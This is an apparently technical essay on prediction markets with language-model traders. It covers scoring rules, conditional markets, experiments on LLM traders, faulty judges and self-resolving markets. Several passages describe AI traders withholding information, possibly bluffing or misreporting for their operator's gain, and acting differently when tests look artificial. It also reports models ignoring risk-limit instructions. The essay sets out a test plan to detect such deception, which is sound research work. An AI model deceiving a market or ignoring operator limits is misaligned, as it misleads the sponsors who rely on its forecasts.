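A trader's forecast can affect the event it predicts even if the trader does nothing else. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that number. Let f(p) be the probability of a run after the AI publishes p. A forecast p is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p.

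The example has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these three forecasts would be honest. In an LMSR that opens at 0.5 with b = 100 and closes after one trade, forecasting 0.6 earns an average of 2.0 dollars, and forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 earns an average of 36.8. A profit-maximising trader therefore has a strong reason to make the outcome more predictable, but is indifferent between calming the depositors and frightening them.

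The best-paid forecast usually isn't honest either. By the tangent formula for proper rules, a forecaster who publishes p on a yes/no question expects G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Setting the slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p) / G″(p),

so the error grows with the forecast's influence, f′. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by half a point, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 0.6. In the same one-trade LMSR, the trader instead does best by publishing 0.82, which raises the true chance to 0.71 and earns 5.5 dollars on average instead of 2.0.

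Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in every case. On yes/no questions with limited influence, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the sponsor likes, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even the yes/no rule can be impractical, since taking G to be proportional to e^(20p) cuts the error in the example to 0.025 but makes the penalty for a small misreport about 485 million times smaller near 0 than near 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a similar model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

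Having many traders should help. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. This makes sense if each trader is too small to move the price much, because it must then take the event's probability as given. In an LMSR, however, one rich system trading last can still move the price a long way, so it faces the incentive in the example.

The usual proof of honesty assumes that forecasts do not influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy's explicit statement of this assumption in 1956. The simplest way for a sponsor to make it true is to hide the price from the people whose behaviour it would change until the event is over. This is often feasible because AI systems can trade in a closed market. A sponsor who suspects that leaked prices are affecting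 the event can watch whether it responds to unexplained price moves, though news that affects both the price and the event will look much the same.

### When the sponsor acts on the price

Keeping the price secret can't help if the sponsor is the one who reacts to it. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a firm that asks whether a new electric car will sell and builds it only if the reports are favourable. If the firm doesn't build the car, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

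The natural solution is to run a conditional market for each option. Traders in one market forecast whether design A will succeed if the firm builds it, and traders in the other do the same for design B. The firm builds the design whose market has the higher price, settles that market and cancels every trade in the other.

Traders lose nothing on cancelled trades, so lying can be profitable. Suppose design B is correctly priced at 0.9 and design A is priced at 0.5, but one trader knows that A's price should be 0.8. If the trader only corrects A's price, the firm still builds B, cancels the trades on A and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also pushes B's price down to 0.7, the firm builds A, which is the worse car. The false trade on B is cancelled, and the trader expects to make 19.3 dollars from the honest trade on A. Chen, Gao and colleagues report a general result by Othman and Sandholm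 that no scoring rule strictly rewards honest conditional forecasts if the decision maker always picks the option with the highest forecast.

Later work by Chen and Kash, and by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder for markets with many traders, restores honesty by making the choice random. Every option must have some chance πⱼ of selection, even those the market rates as poor. If the draw picks option j, each trader receives

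[score of its new forecast for j − score of the old one] / πⱼ.

This payment arrives with probability πⱼ, so πⱼ cancels out of the expected payment. The trader expects the same total as if the sponsor had tried every option and scored every forecast, and it gains nothing by changing the odds. Suppose the firm gives the higher-priced design a 95 percent chance and the other 5 percent. Correcting A's price still earns an expected 19.3 dollars, but pushing B's price down to 0.7 now costs 11.6 dollars, so the honest trader does better.

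For this remedy to work, the firm must build the apparently worse design one time in twenty, and everyone must believe that it will. Payments on an unlikely option also become very large. At b = 100, if design A has a 5 percent chance of being built, the worst-case loss on it rises from 69.3 to 1,386 dollars, and a trader who moves its price from 0.5 to 0.8 may need a deposit of 1,833 dollars instead of 91.6. As it stands, the method also fails for a trader who cares which option wins, such as the supplier of A's batteries.

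Random choice also fixes a problem that arises even when traders are honest. If the firm will build A only after its own engineers report good news, the conditional price should reflect that news, so the price overstates how well A would do without it. When the odds of each choice depend only on the market's prices, the choice reveals no hidden information.

A sponsor with thousands of small, reversible choices, such as which version of a web page to show, can randomise. It usually can't do this for a single large decision, and it should be suspicious of a late fall in the price of a rejected option, particularly if the seller also holds a large position in the chosen one. It may do better to ask about facts it can check whatever it decides, such as next year's battery prices, and choose between designs itself using the forecasts.

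## Testing the market with language models

The proofs in earlier sections apply to traders that learn correctly from prices, calculate their trades correctly and try to maximise profit. Language models may do none of this reliably, so a sponsor needs evidence from markets in which models have traded. Two experiments, both using an LMSR with b = 100, provide most of this evidence. Galanis gave three traders separate pieces of private information and checked whether the final price combined them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of a small model the same quiz questions and measured how often they were wrong together.

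### Four puzzles with known answers

In Galanis's experiment, three language models act as traders and forecast whether a fictional company's profits will exceed a million. The answer depends on whether sales exceed a million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each of these three conditions is true with probability one half, independently of the others, and every trader knows the rules. The traders take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each gets one, two or three turns. Each has 1,000 pounds to spend.

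- Easy: each trader knows one fact, and the answer is yes if at least two facts are true. All three are true.
- Medium: each trader knows one fact, and the answer is yes only if all three are true. The third trader's fact is false.
- Hard: the rules are the same as in the medium puzzle, but all three facts are true.
- Very hard: each trader knows two facts, and the answer is yes if exactly two are true. All three are true, so the answer is no.

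Ideal traders would solve every puzzle in three trades. In the hard puzzle, the first trader knows that A is true and sets the price at 0.25. The second infers from that price that A is true, adds its own knowledge of B and moves the price to 0.5. The third moves it to 1.

The very hard puzzle is a version of a well-known riddle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. The first trader sees that B and C are true and sets the price at 0.5. If both had been false, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is true. The second trader sees that A and C are true and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, it would have worked out the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader can't see C, so it has to infer that C is true by reasoning about what the second trader learned from the first. It should then move the price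 to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and gemma3:4b. Eight of the twelve teams had three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is "right" if its final price is within 0.1 of the true value and "confidently wrong" if it is within 0.1 of the opposite value.

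| Puzzle | Median probability on the true answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

In theory, difficulty shouldn't matter, because all four securities are separable, so the price should end at the truth in every equilibrium. In practice, the typical January market did well when traders had to interpret at most one other trader's signal and badly when they had to interpret more. Galanis compares this with laboratory studies in which most people manage no more than about two steps of such reasoning.

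The medium puzzle is a weaker test than its position suggests, because the third trader, who always trades last, knows that its own fact is false and can settle the question alone. Success on it shows that the last trader understood the rules, but is little evidence of learning from prices.

Each puzzle also had the same true answer in every market. In both of the harder puzzles, the least capable teams' prices drifted towards about 0.75. That looks fairly good in the hard puzzle, where the answer is yes, and bad in the very hard one, where it is no. But the price may only reflect a habit of buying "yes". A sponsor who copies these puzzles should vary which facts are true.

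### Who lost money, and what made no difference

In the January markets, traders lost an average of 46 pounds each, whereas ideal traders would have gained 25. Traders' combined profit depends only on the opening and final prices, so these losses mean that the final price had a worse logarithmic score, on average, than the arbitrary opening price of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The median market put a probability of 0.91 on the truth, but a minority of very inaccurate markets outweighed the good ones. On average, a real sponsor would have made a profit but received a forecast worse than the opening price.

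More capable teams did better mainly by avoiding very large errors. Galanis measured capability with a public index on which the teams ranged from 7 to 46. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range cut the average log error by about 8.6 but had no detectable effect on the error in the median market. A model's profit rose with its own capability and fell with its rivals'. Past profits therefore partly reflect how strong a model's rivals were, and a sponsor can't directly compare profits from markets with different entrants.

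Three changes made no detectable difference to accuracy: telling traders to maximise profit over all rounds instead of the current one, letting them post public comments, and running the market for longer. The experiment would probably have detected changes in average log error of about 0.8 from comments, 1.1 from the profit instruction and 2.0 from duration, but it could have missed smaller effects. In a later run of 1,728 markets, traders were told what the first run had found, and that didn't detectably help either.

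The result for the strategic instruction has two possible explanations. The models might have planned ahead in ways that don't harm the final price, as the theory allows, or they might not have planned at all. Their messages suggest that they didn't plan.

In markets with comments, traders wrote private notes averaging 84 words and public comments averaging 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and traders were most secretive in the first round and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. But they were also more open in round 6 of markets they knew would last nine rounds, when the trader commenting still had another turn. The first two traders barely became more open on their own last turns, when secrecy could no longer earn them anything.

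These models concealed information without following a coherent plan over several rounds. Bluffing takes planning, so this is some reassurance to a sponsor worried about bluffing, but not much, because nobody trained these models to make money from trading. Also, a trader can withhold a fact in its comments while revealing it fully through its trades, which are all that the sponsor pays for.

### What the April models did differently

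The April models solved every medium market and were never confidently wrong on the easy one. On the hard puzzle they did only slightly better than the four most capable January teams, which were right 43.8 percent of the time and confidently wrong 16.0 percent of the time.

On the very hard puzzle, the April models were right no more often than the January models, but two thirds of their markets ended within 0.1 of 0.5, compared with 37.6 percent in January. Each trader would honestly estimate 0.5 from its own two facts if it ignored everyone else's trades, so the newer models seem to have mostly stated a sensible private opinion without learning from the price. A sponsor who sees a price of 0.5 on such a question is at least not misled, but has paid for a market that didn't combine the traders' information.

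AI companies have released stronger models since April 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. A current model may well solve the very hard puzzle. This is worth checking, because a general gain in capability between January and April didn't improve every kind of reasoning the market needs.

### Ten copies of one model

Unlike Galanis's traders, those in the experiment by Begin and colleagues had no differing information to combine. All ten were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and all saw the same question with one right and one wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each copy started with 100 dollars and carried its winnings or losses from one question to the next over 50 questions.

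Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of a language model picked the right answer between 66.0 and 69.6 percent of the time, while a single copy alone did so 70.2 percent of the time. The copies tended to get the same questions wrong, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70 across pairs.

A formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into an effective number of forecasters. Suppose N forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

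σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

If M forecasters made independent errors of the same size, the variance of their average would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, M is about 1.4. However large N becomes, M never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.70 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
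| No limit | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |

The formula describes a plain average of errors, but an LMSR price depends on budgets and on who traded last. Begin and colleagues use the formula as an approximation and note that nobody has derived it from how prices move. It is still consistent with their finding that extra copies didn't help.

### Where the shared errors come from

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. They compared public versions of the same model from before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion version. It rose more in a third pair, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model in that pair was close to guessing, and random guesses make errors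 look independent.

Preference training also raised the accuracy of the larger Tulu model from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, so a sponsor should not necessarily look for models without it. More varied errors are worth having only if the loss of accuracy is smaller than those 10.2 points.

Some cheaper remedies partly worked. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Running the copies at different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

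Using different models helped most. Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.40 between two models from different families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Three systems from different families are worth about 1.7 independent forecasters by the formula, and ten are worth about 2.2. A sponsor therefore gets most of the benefit from the first few families.

Other work suggests that correlated errors won't disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which used models as judges instead of forecasters, a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes.

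*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for real forecasting questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is probably too strong, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts bad luck as a mistake. Suppose every question is a fair coin toss, and two forecasters each report 0.5 plus a small mistake, independent of the other's, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their measured errors still have a correlation of 0.96, because each toss shifts both errors by the same amount. A sponsor can avoid this by using puzzles for which it knows the right forecast and subtracting that forecast instead of the outcome.

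These figures also understate the value of private information. Ten copies of one model that each read a different confidential file might be worth much more than 1.4 forecasters, if they can combine what they read. Begin and colleagues tested whether trading removes the errors of traders who all know the same things. Sponsors build markets to combine what different traders know, and Galanis's puzzles are closer to that case.

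### Trading compared with debate

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate, in which the ten agents read each other's arguments before giving a final answer. They told some agents, the adversaries, to identify the truth and then bet or argue against it. With nine honest agents and one adversary, debate was right 74.0 percent of the time and the market 67.6 percent, though the margins of error overlap. With five of each, debate was right 67.3 percent of the time and the market 59.2 percent.

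The market overtook debate when adversaries were in the majority. With two honest agents and eight adversaries, debate fell to 50.0 percent and the market got 58.8. With one honest agent and nine adversaries, debate fell to 44.0 percent and the market got 59.6. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments in debate spread faster than honest agents can correct them. In the market, adversaries also tend to lose money by betting against the truth, which presumably weakens them over the 50 questions.

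When the researchers made the adversaries skip any trade where the true answer's price was already above 0.65, the market's accuracy with eight adversaries rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent. But an adversary would follow such a rule only to avoid losing money, so one with a large enough stake outside the market would keep trading.

The evidence for these comparisons is narrow. The main model is small and old, the questions are two-choice quiz items with known answers, and the agents claimed 90 to 100 percent confidence almost regardless of how often they were right. The betting rule also differs from the one that elicits honest forecasts in an LMSR. An agent buys its chosen answer only if its confidence c exceeds the price p, and then spends the fraction c − p of its wealth (up to 95 percent).

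Suppose an agent favours "yes" with a confidence of 0.6 and the price of yes is 0.9. An honest trader would lower the price to 0.6, but this rule makes the agent do nothing, so agents that agree on the answer can never correct one another's overconfidence. The rule can also push the price past the agent's own confidence. If the price is 0.5 and an agent with a confidence of 0.6 has 300 dollars, it spends 30 dollars and moves the price to 0.63. The experiment is good evidence about shared errors among copies of small models, but it doesn't test whether an LMSR makes models report honestly, because a fixed formula chose every stake.

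### Honest beliefs, bad trades

Galanis let the models choose their own trades, and one printed transcript shows how that can go wrong. In an easy market that opened at 0.5, the first trader correctly worked out that the probability of yes was 0.75. It should have bought 110 securities, but it bought 534 and moved the price to 0.995. In its private note, it described that price as "still below my true belief".

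The trader could expect to lose 64.7 pounds on this purchase, given its own belief, and to earn 13.1 pounds from the honest trade. The answer happened to be yes, so the trade made money, the market ended at the right price, and anyone who looked only at the result would have counted it as a success.

The layout of the prompt may have contributed. It listed the effects of buying 1, 5, 10 or 20 securities, then jumped to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of what the trader could afford. From a starting price of 0.5, buying 20 securities raises the price to 0.55, while buying a quarter of the maximum raises it to about 0.94. No listed option brought the price close to 0.75, and the trader picked the "half" option.

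A sponsor can keep a trader from miscalculating its purchase by asking for a probability and having software compute the purchase, since the two are equivalent in an LMSR. The trader must still be free to choose the probability, and the software should show the trader its maximum loss.

Evidence from public exchanges suggests that traders often convert their beliefs into trades badly, and that doing so is expensive. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five trading rules to one archive of forecasts from an AI agent on the exchange Polymarket. Betting a flat 10 dollars on every forecast that seemed profitable returned −10.7 percent. Betting more where the forecast differed more from the price returned −55.5 percent. Filtering trades and limiting their size returned +15.9 percent.

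The archive contained only about 60 trades, some on questions still open at the end. The forecasts were also poor, with an average squared error of 0.329, while always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A sponsor who saw only the +15.9 percent could easily have mistaken this system for a good forecaster. Wang and colleagues also describe a trial called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each managed $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent, and they often ignored instructions in the prompt about limiting risk.

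Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain why a trader's profit can fail to reflect the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose the right probability is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and a model believes 0.9. The model's forecast is less accurate than the price. If it buys a single security, it still gains about 10 cents on average, because it is right that the price is too low. If it instead moves the price to 0.9 in an LMSR market with b = 100, it loses 29.1 dollars on average. Only the second trade penalizes the model's overconfidence. Gu and colleagues also show that other common betting rules, including Kelly's, can lose money on forecasts that are more accurate than the price.

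A similar gap between belief and action appears outside markets. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a small grid to find a key and a door. In three examples they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still tried to walk that way. Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the value it lost through actions that didn't match its estimated beliefs from 0.47 to 0.27 on the paper's scale.

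The same model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through its written reasoning, so a sponsor shouldn't take a trader's explanation as proof of why it traded. An explanation such as the one about 0.995 can still reveal an arithmetic mistake.

### Telling three failures apart

A bad price can come from a trader that has a wrong belief, makes the wrong trade despite a reasonable belief, or deliberately misreports. The sponsor should replace or retrain the trader if it forecasts badly, change the interface if it trades clumsily, and change the incentives if it misleads.

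To separate them, the sponsor needs two numbers besides the price. One is the right forecast given everything the trader has been told, which the sponsor knows if it planted the information itself. The other is the trader's own probability, reported privately before the trade. Then

price − right forecast = (private report − right forecast) + (price − private report).

The first bracket measures the error in belief, and the second measures how far the trade departs from the reported belief. Either a mistake or a lie can make the second bracket large. To distinguish them, the sponsor can run the same test with and without a reason to lie, for instance by giving the trader one turn in some runs and two in others.

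The launch question from earlier is an example. The product needs both hardware and software, and the market opens at 0.25. The sponsor tells trader A that the hardware is ready, so the right forecast is 0.5. The table gives invented results for four kinds of trader.

| Trader A | Private report | Price after its trade, if it has one turn | Price after its first trade, if it has two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
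| Honest and competent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong belief | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clumsy trading | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Withholding information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the two-turn market, a price of 0.25 would look like ignorance to anyone without the private report and the one-turn comparison. The same design can also detect bluffing. If the sponsor tells A that the hardware is late, an honest A moves the price close to 0 in both the one-turn and two-turn markets, while a bluffing A raises it to 0.5 only when it has a second turn.

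Private reports are useful only if the trader has no reason to falsify them. The sponsor should pay for them with an ordinary scoring rule, hide them from the other traders and keep them out of any decision that the trader cares about. A profit-maximising trader then does best by telling the sponsor the truth in private, even if it bluffs in the market. A system that isn't trying to maximise profit may lie in both places. Planted information helps here too, because a trader that honestly misunderstands it should make the same error however many turns it has, whereas one that lies for advantage should stop when lying no longer benefits it.

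Asking a model for its belief can also change its next trade, because a model that has just written "0.5" may trade more consistently with that number. The sponsor can avoid this by starting two runs from the same prompt and asking one for a probability and the other for a trade. The answers will differ somewhat by chance, so the comparison needs many runs.

### A test plan for the sponsor

Most of these tests use invented questions, so the sponsor can run them before it puts any money at risk.

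1. Test the arithmetic alone. Tell each system to treat 0.75 as its belief, show it a price of 0.5 and see where its trade leaves the price. Repeat with other numbers, including beliefs below the price. If the results miss by more than a few percentage points, switch to an interface that accepts probabilities.

2. Check that the beliefs are consistent. Ask for the probability of an event and, in a separate run, for the probability that it won't happen, or ask about several overlapping ranges of a share price. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did this with 14 related questions about a stock. The answers of the model GPT-OSS-120B would have allowed a riskless profit of at least 0.1 percent of the stake on 48 of 100 occasions, and at least 1 percent on 6. Inconsistent answers must be partly wrong, so this test doesn't have to wait for an outcome. But consistent answers can be wrong as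 well.

3. Plant signals and script the other traders. Replace all but one of the traders with programs that make ideal trades, and see whether the remaining system reaches the right price. In Galanis's markets, a bad final price could come from a third trader that reasoned badly or from a first trader whose clumsy purchase told the others nothing. Scripted partners separate the two. Use puzzles of several difficulties and make "yes" the right answer in half of them.

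4. Add a reason to mislead. Compare one turn with two, as above. Then tell the system that its operator also receives one dollar for each percentage point of the final price, and let it trade last. With a belief of 0.6 and b = 100, an honest trader stops at 0.6, while one that maximises its total income goes to 0.775, as the previous section calculated. If repeated trades vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sponsor needs about 63 runs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05.

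5. Measure the shared errors. Subtract the right forecast from each system's private report on the planted questions and compute the correlation for each pair of systems. If two systems have a correlation near 1 and no exclusive data, the second adds little, so the sponsor can drop the weaker one.

6. Run the full market with every system on questions that have resolved but whose answers the systems can't know. Compare the final price with the best single system and with a plain average of the private reports. Ten copies of Llama would have failed this test, since one copy did as well as the market.

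Systems may behave differently in a live market, especially if the planted questions look artificial or the money at stake is much larger. To make the planted questions less conspicuous, the sponsor can write them in the style of its real questions and mix them with live ones. It can also keep collecting private reports on a random tenth of the live questions. If the gap between those reports and the trades widens after operators start earning real money, the sponsor should repeat the fourth test before relying on the next forecast.

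## Paying out when the answer is late, disputed or never known

The tests above use questions whose answers the sponsor already knows. On a live question, somebody has to decide what happened before the sponsor can pay anyone. That decision may come late or be wrong, and on some questions nobody can make it.

Every honesty result so far depends on the judge's ruling, because traders are paid according to it. If the judge is unreliable, the one-trade proof shows only that traders forecast the ruling honestly. The cap on the sponsor's loss still holds, because it covers every possible ruling. A market with an unreliable judge can therefore run smoothly while producing forecasts of the ruling rather than the true outcome.

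### Forecasting the judge

Let p be a trader's probability of yes, and let e be the chance that the judge gets the answer wrong, whichever answer is true. The trader moves the price to its probability that the judge will say yes:

r = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, r = 0.1 + 0.8p, so honest prices stay between 0.1 and 0.9. A sponsor who knows the error rate can reverse the formula to convert the price of 0.74 in the earlier example to a belief of 0.8. Restoring the lost incentives is harder. The table uses an LMSR with b = 100.

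| | Perfect judge | Judge wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the trader believes 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.892 |
| Price if the trader believes 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| Expected profit from the database search (dollars) | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Expected profit from correcting 0.99 to 0.999 (dollars) | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Raising b to 158 would make the search as profitable as before, but it would also raise the maximum loss from 69 dollars to 109. No affordable change would restore the reward for accuracy about near-certainties.

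Predictable errors are worse than random ones. Suppose the judge relies on a single news site, and one trader knows that the site has reported the wrong answer. The trader can push the price from 0.74 towards 0 and earn up to 134.7 dollars, although it is sure that the true answer is yes. The sponsor can't correct this with the formula, because the judge's average error rate doesn't show which questions it will get wrong.

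A sponsor that judges its own market has a conflict of interest. If the market opened at 0.5 and closed at 0.95, the sponsor pays 64.2 dollars on yes and collects 230.3 on no, so it gains 294.4 dollars by falsely ruling "no". Traders who suspect this will move their prices towards the answer that suits the sponsor. Appointing a judge with no stake in the result removes the suspicion.

Delay has a cost even when the judge is perfect. Model A had to deposit 51.1 dollars to move the price from 0.5 to 0.7, for an expected profit of 8.2 dollars. At 4 percent interest, locking up that deposit for five years means losing 11.1 dollars in interest, so a sensible operator would decline the trade. The sponsor can fix this by paying interest on deposits.

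### What goes wrong on a real exchange

The exchange Polymarket leaves most rulings to outsiders. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it. Otherwise, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on it. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a dispute rate of about 1 percent. Many disputes are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that over half the challenges in its data concerned answers proposed too early.

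A disputed market can be settled wrongly. One market in March 2025, with about $7 million in trading volume, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", others challenged it, and the final ruling was still "yes". Liu and colleagues point out that anyone could check the evidence, but this didn't protect the traders who had been right.

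A trader who can sway the ruling is in the same position as one who can bring about the event. At b = 100, a trader who buys the false answer when its price is 0.01 and then corrupts the judge can collect 460.5 dollars. Liu and colleagues therefore require voters to post a stake that they lose if a trusted reviewer later overturns a false ruling. The stake needed to control the vote must at least equal the possible gain from cheating. Voters also need enough pay to make checking worthwhile. In simulations based on Polymarket's history, that pay came to at most about 120 dollars for 99 percent of the markets the scheme could secure, under mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking. That amount is cheap for an exchange but exceeds the whole subsidy of an LMSR with b = 100, so a sponsor of small markets would do better to hire one careful person to judge the outcomes.

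### Letting the last trader settle the market

Some questions could never be answered by any judge, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. For these, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes using the last trader's forecast in place of a judge's answer.

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast, replaces the current one with its own, and doesn't return.
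2. After each forecast, the market closes with probability α.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier trader receives b Σᵢ rᵢ ln(newᵢ/oldᵢ), where rᵢ is the probability that the final forecast gives to outcome i.

A security on yes pays r dollars, where r is the final forecast, instead of 1 or 0. Model A paid 51.1 dollars for 84.7 securities. If r is 0.9, the securities pay 76.3 dollars and Model A makes a profit of 25.2 dollars.

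A trader does best under this formula by reporting the final forecast it expects. If everyone is honest and the last trader has learned from all the earlier forecasts, that expectation equals the trader's own belief, because no trader can predict which way further honest evidence will move its belief.

However, a trader can also influence the final forecast. In an example from the paper, the price is 0.5 and the first trader's signal will lead it to believe either 0.49 or 0.99. The second trader, whose report settles the market, knows almost nothing. If b = 100 and the first trader believes 0.49, it earns about 2 cents by reporting honestly. If it reports 0.99 instead, the second trader believes it and also reports about 0.99, and the first trader earns about $63.70.

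The remedy is to put enough informed traders between each scored trader and the last one. Their evidence reduces a false report's influence on the final forecast at least as fast as (1 − δ)ᵏ, where δ measures how informative the weakest signals are. The last k traders get a flat fee because too few others follow them to dilute a false report. Because the market closes at random, they don't know that their reports won't affect their pay.

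When each trader has a test that is right 80 percent of the time, as on the batch question, the paper's formula gives k = 6 later traders. The formula is cautious, since at an opening price of 0.5 one later trader is enough. A trader then earns 19.3 dollars by reporting honestly and loses 2.7 dollars by reversing the test result. But if some tests are right 60 percent of the time and others 90 percent, the formula requires as many as 301 later traders. A sponsor with a dozen AI systems would have to rely on the number actually needed being far smaller.

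Random closing also wastes some markets. To score 14 traders on average with k = 6, the sponsor sets α = 1/(14 + 6) = 0.05. About one market in four then closes within the first six forecasts and pays nobody for accuracy.

### When truth is an equilibrium, and what else is

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each trader does worse by misreporting if all the others are honest. Their proof requires traders to be risk-neutral, start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and know all this about each other. Different signals must lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can infer a trader's signal from its forecast. No signal may be arbitrarily weak or strong. The signals must also be conditionally independent, which is true for the batch question but not the launch question.

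Language models are most likely to fail the last condition, because they often make the same mistakes. If ten models share a misconception, the last model's report confirms the first's, and the market rewards them for agreeing. An ordinary market would eventually penalize them for the error, but here the payouts never depend on an outside fact.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either. If every trader expects all the others to report 0.99 whatever they know, each does best by reporting 0.99 too. The scoring rule makes this unattractive to everyone but the first trader, because repeating the current forecast earns nothing. The first trader earns 63.7 dollars if the market opens at 0.5 with b = 100. In another equilibrium, every trader swaps yes and no. If the market opens at 0.5, this pays exactly as well as honesty, but it is hard to see how separate systems would settle on it without communicating.

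The sponsor could pay traders sooner by scoring each one against the forecast made, say, six steps later, but traders could then each receive an infinite payment by alternating between 0 and 1. Each forecast would contradict the one before it and match the one that determines its trader's pay. Scoring all traders against one final forecast prevents this and, for a yes/no question that opens at 0.5, caps the sponsor's cost at b ln 2 plus the flat fees.

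Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest placing k trusted traders at the end. This suits a sponsor that has its own AI systems and can give them separate evidence and keep them away from the other traders' operators. The researchers call for empirical tests of the whole mechanism. An easy one would be to run it on questions that will later have clear answers and check whether the final forecasts are as good as those from an ordinary LMSR.

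### Paying for evidence

A self-resolving market gives the sponsor a forecast but no reasons for it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts. In its main example, traders forecast which language model is best at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer.

The market is an LMSR whose liquidity b falls as the total quality of the evidence rises. If a trader's evidence lowers liquidity from b to b′, its profit when outcome i occurs is

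b′ ln(newᵢ) − b ln(oldᵢ).

A trader who leaves the forecast alone and only submits evidence makes (b − b′) ln(1/oldᵢ), which is never negative. If the evidence cuts b from 100 to 90, the trader makes 6.9 dollars at a price of 0.5, whatever the answer, and 3.3 dollars on average at a price of 0.9. The average payment is therefore highest when the market is least certain. The sponsor's maximum loss stays at the starting b times ln N, because b never rises.

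Later traders bear part of the cost, because a lower b reduces their reward for moving the price. The sponsor should also avoid running this market as a cost function over securities, because any change in b would then move the price without a trade.

If the event settles in the usual way, a trader does best by submitting all its evidence and its true belief. The harder case is a market that must be settled from the evidence. This market closes after K pieces of evidence, and the program computes θᵢ, the share of them that supports outcome i. The program then draws the winning outcome at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵢ/τ). A higher τ makes the draw more random.

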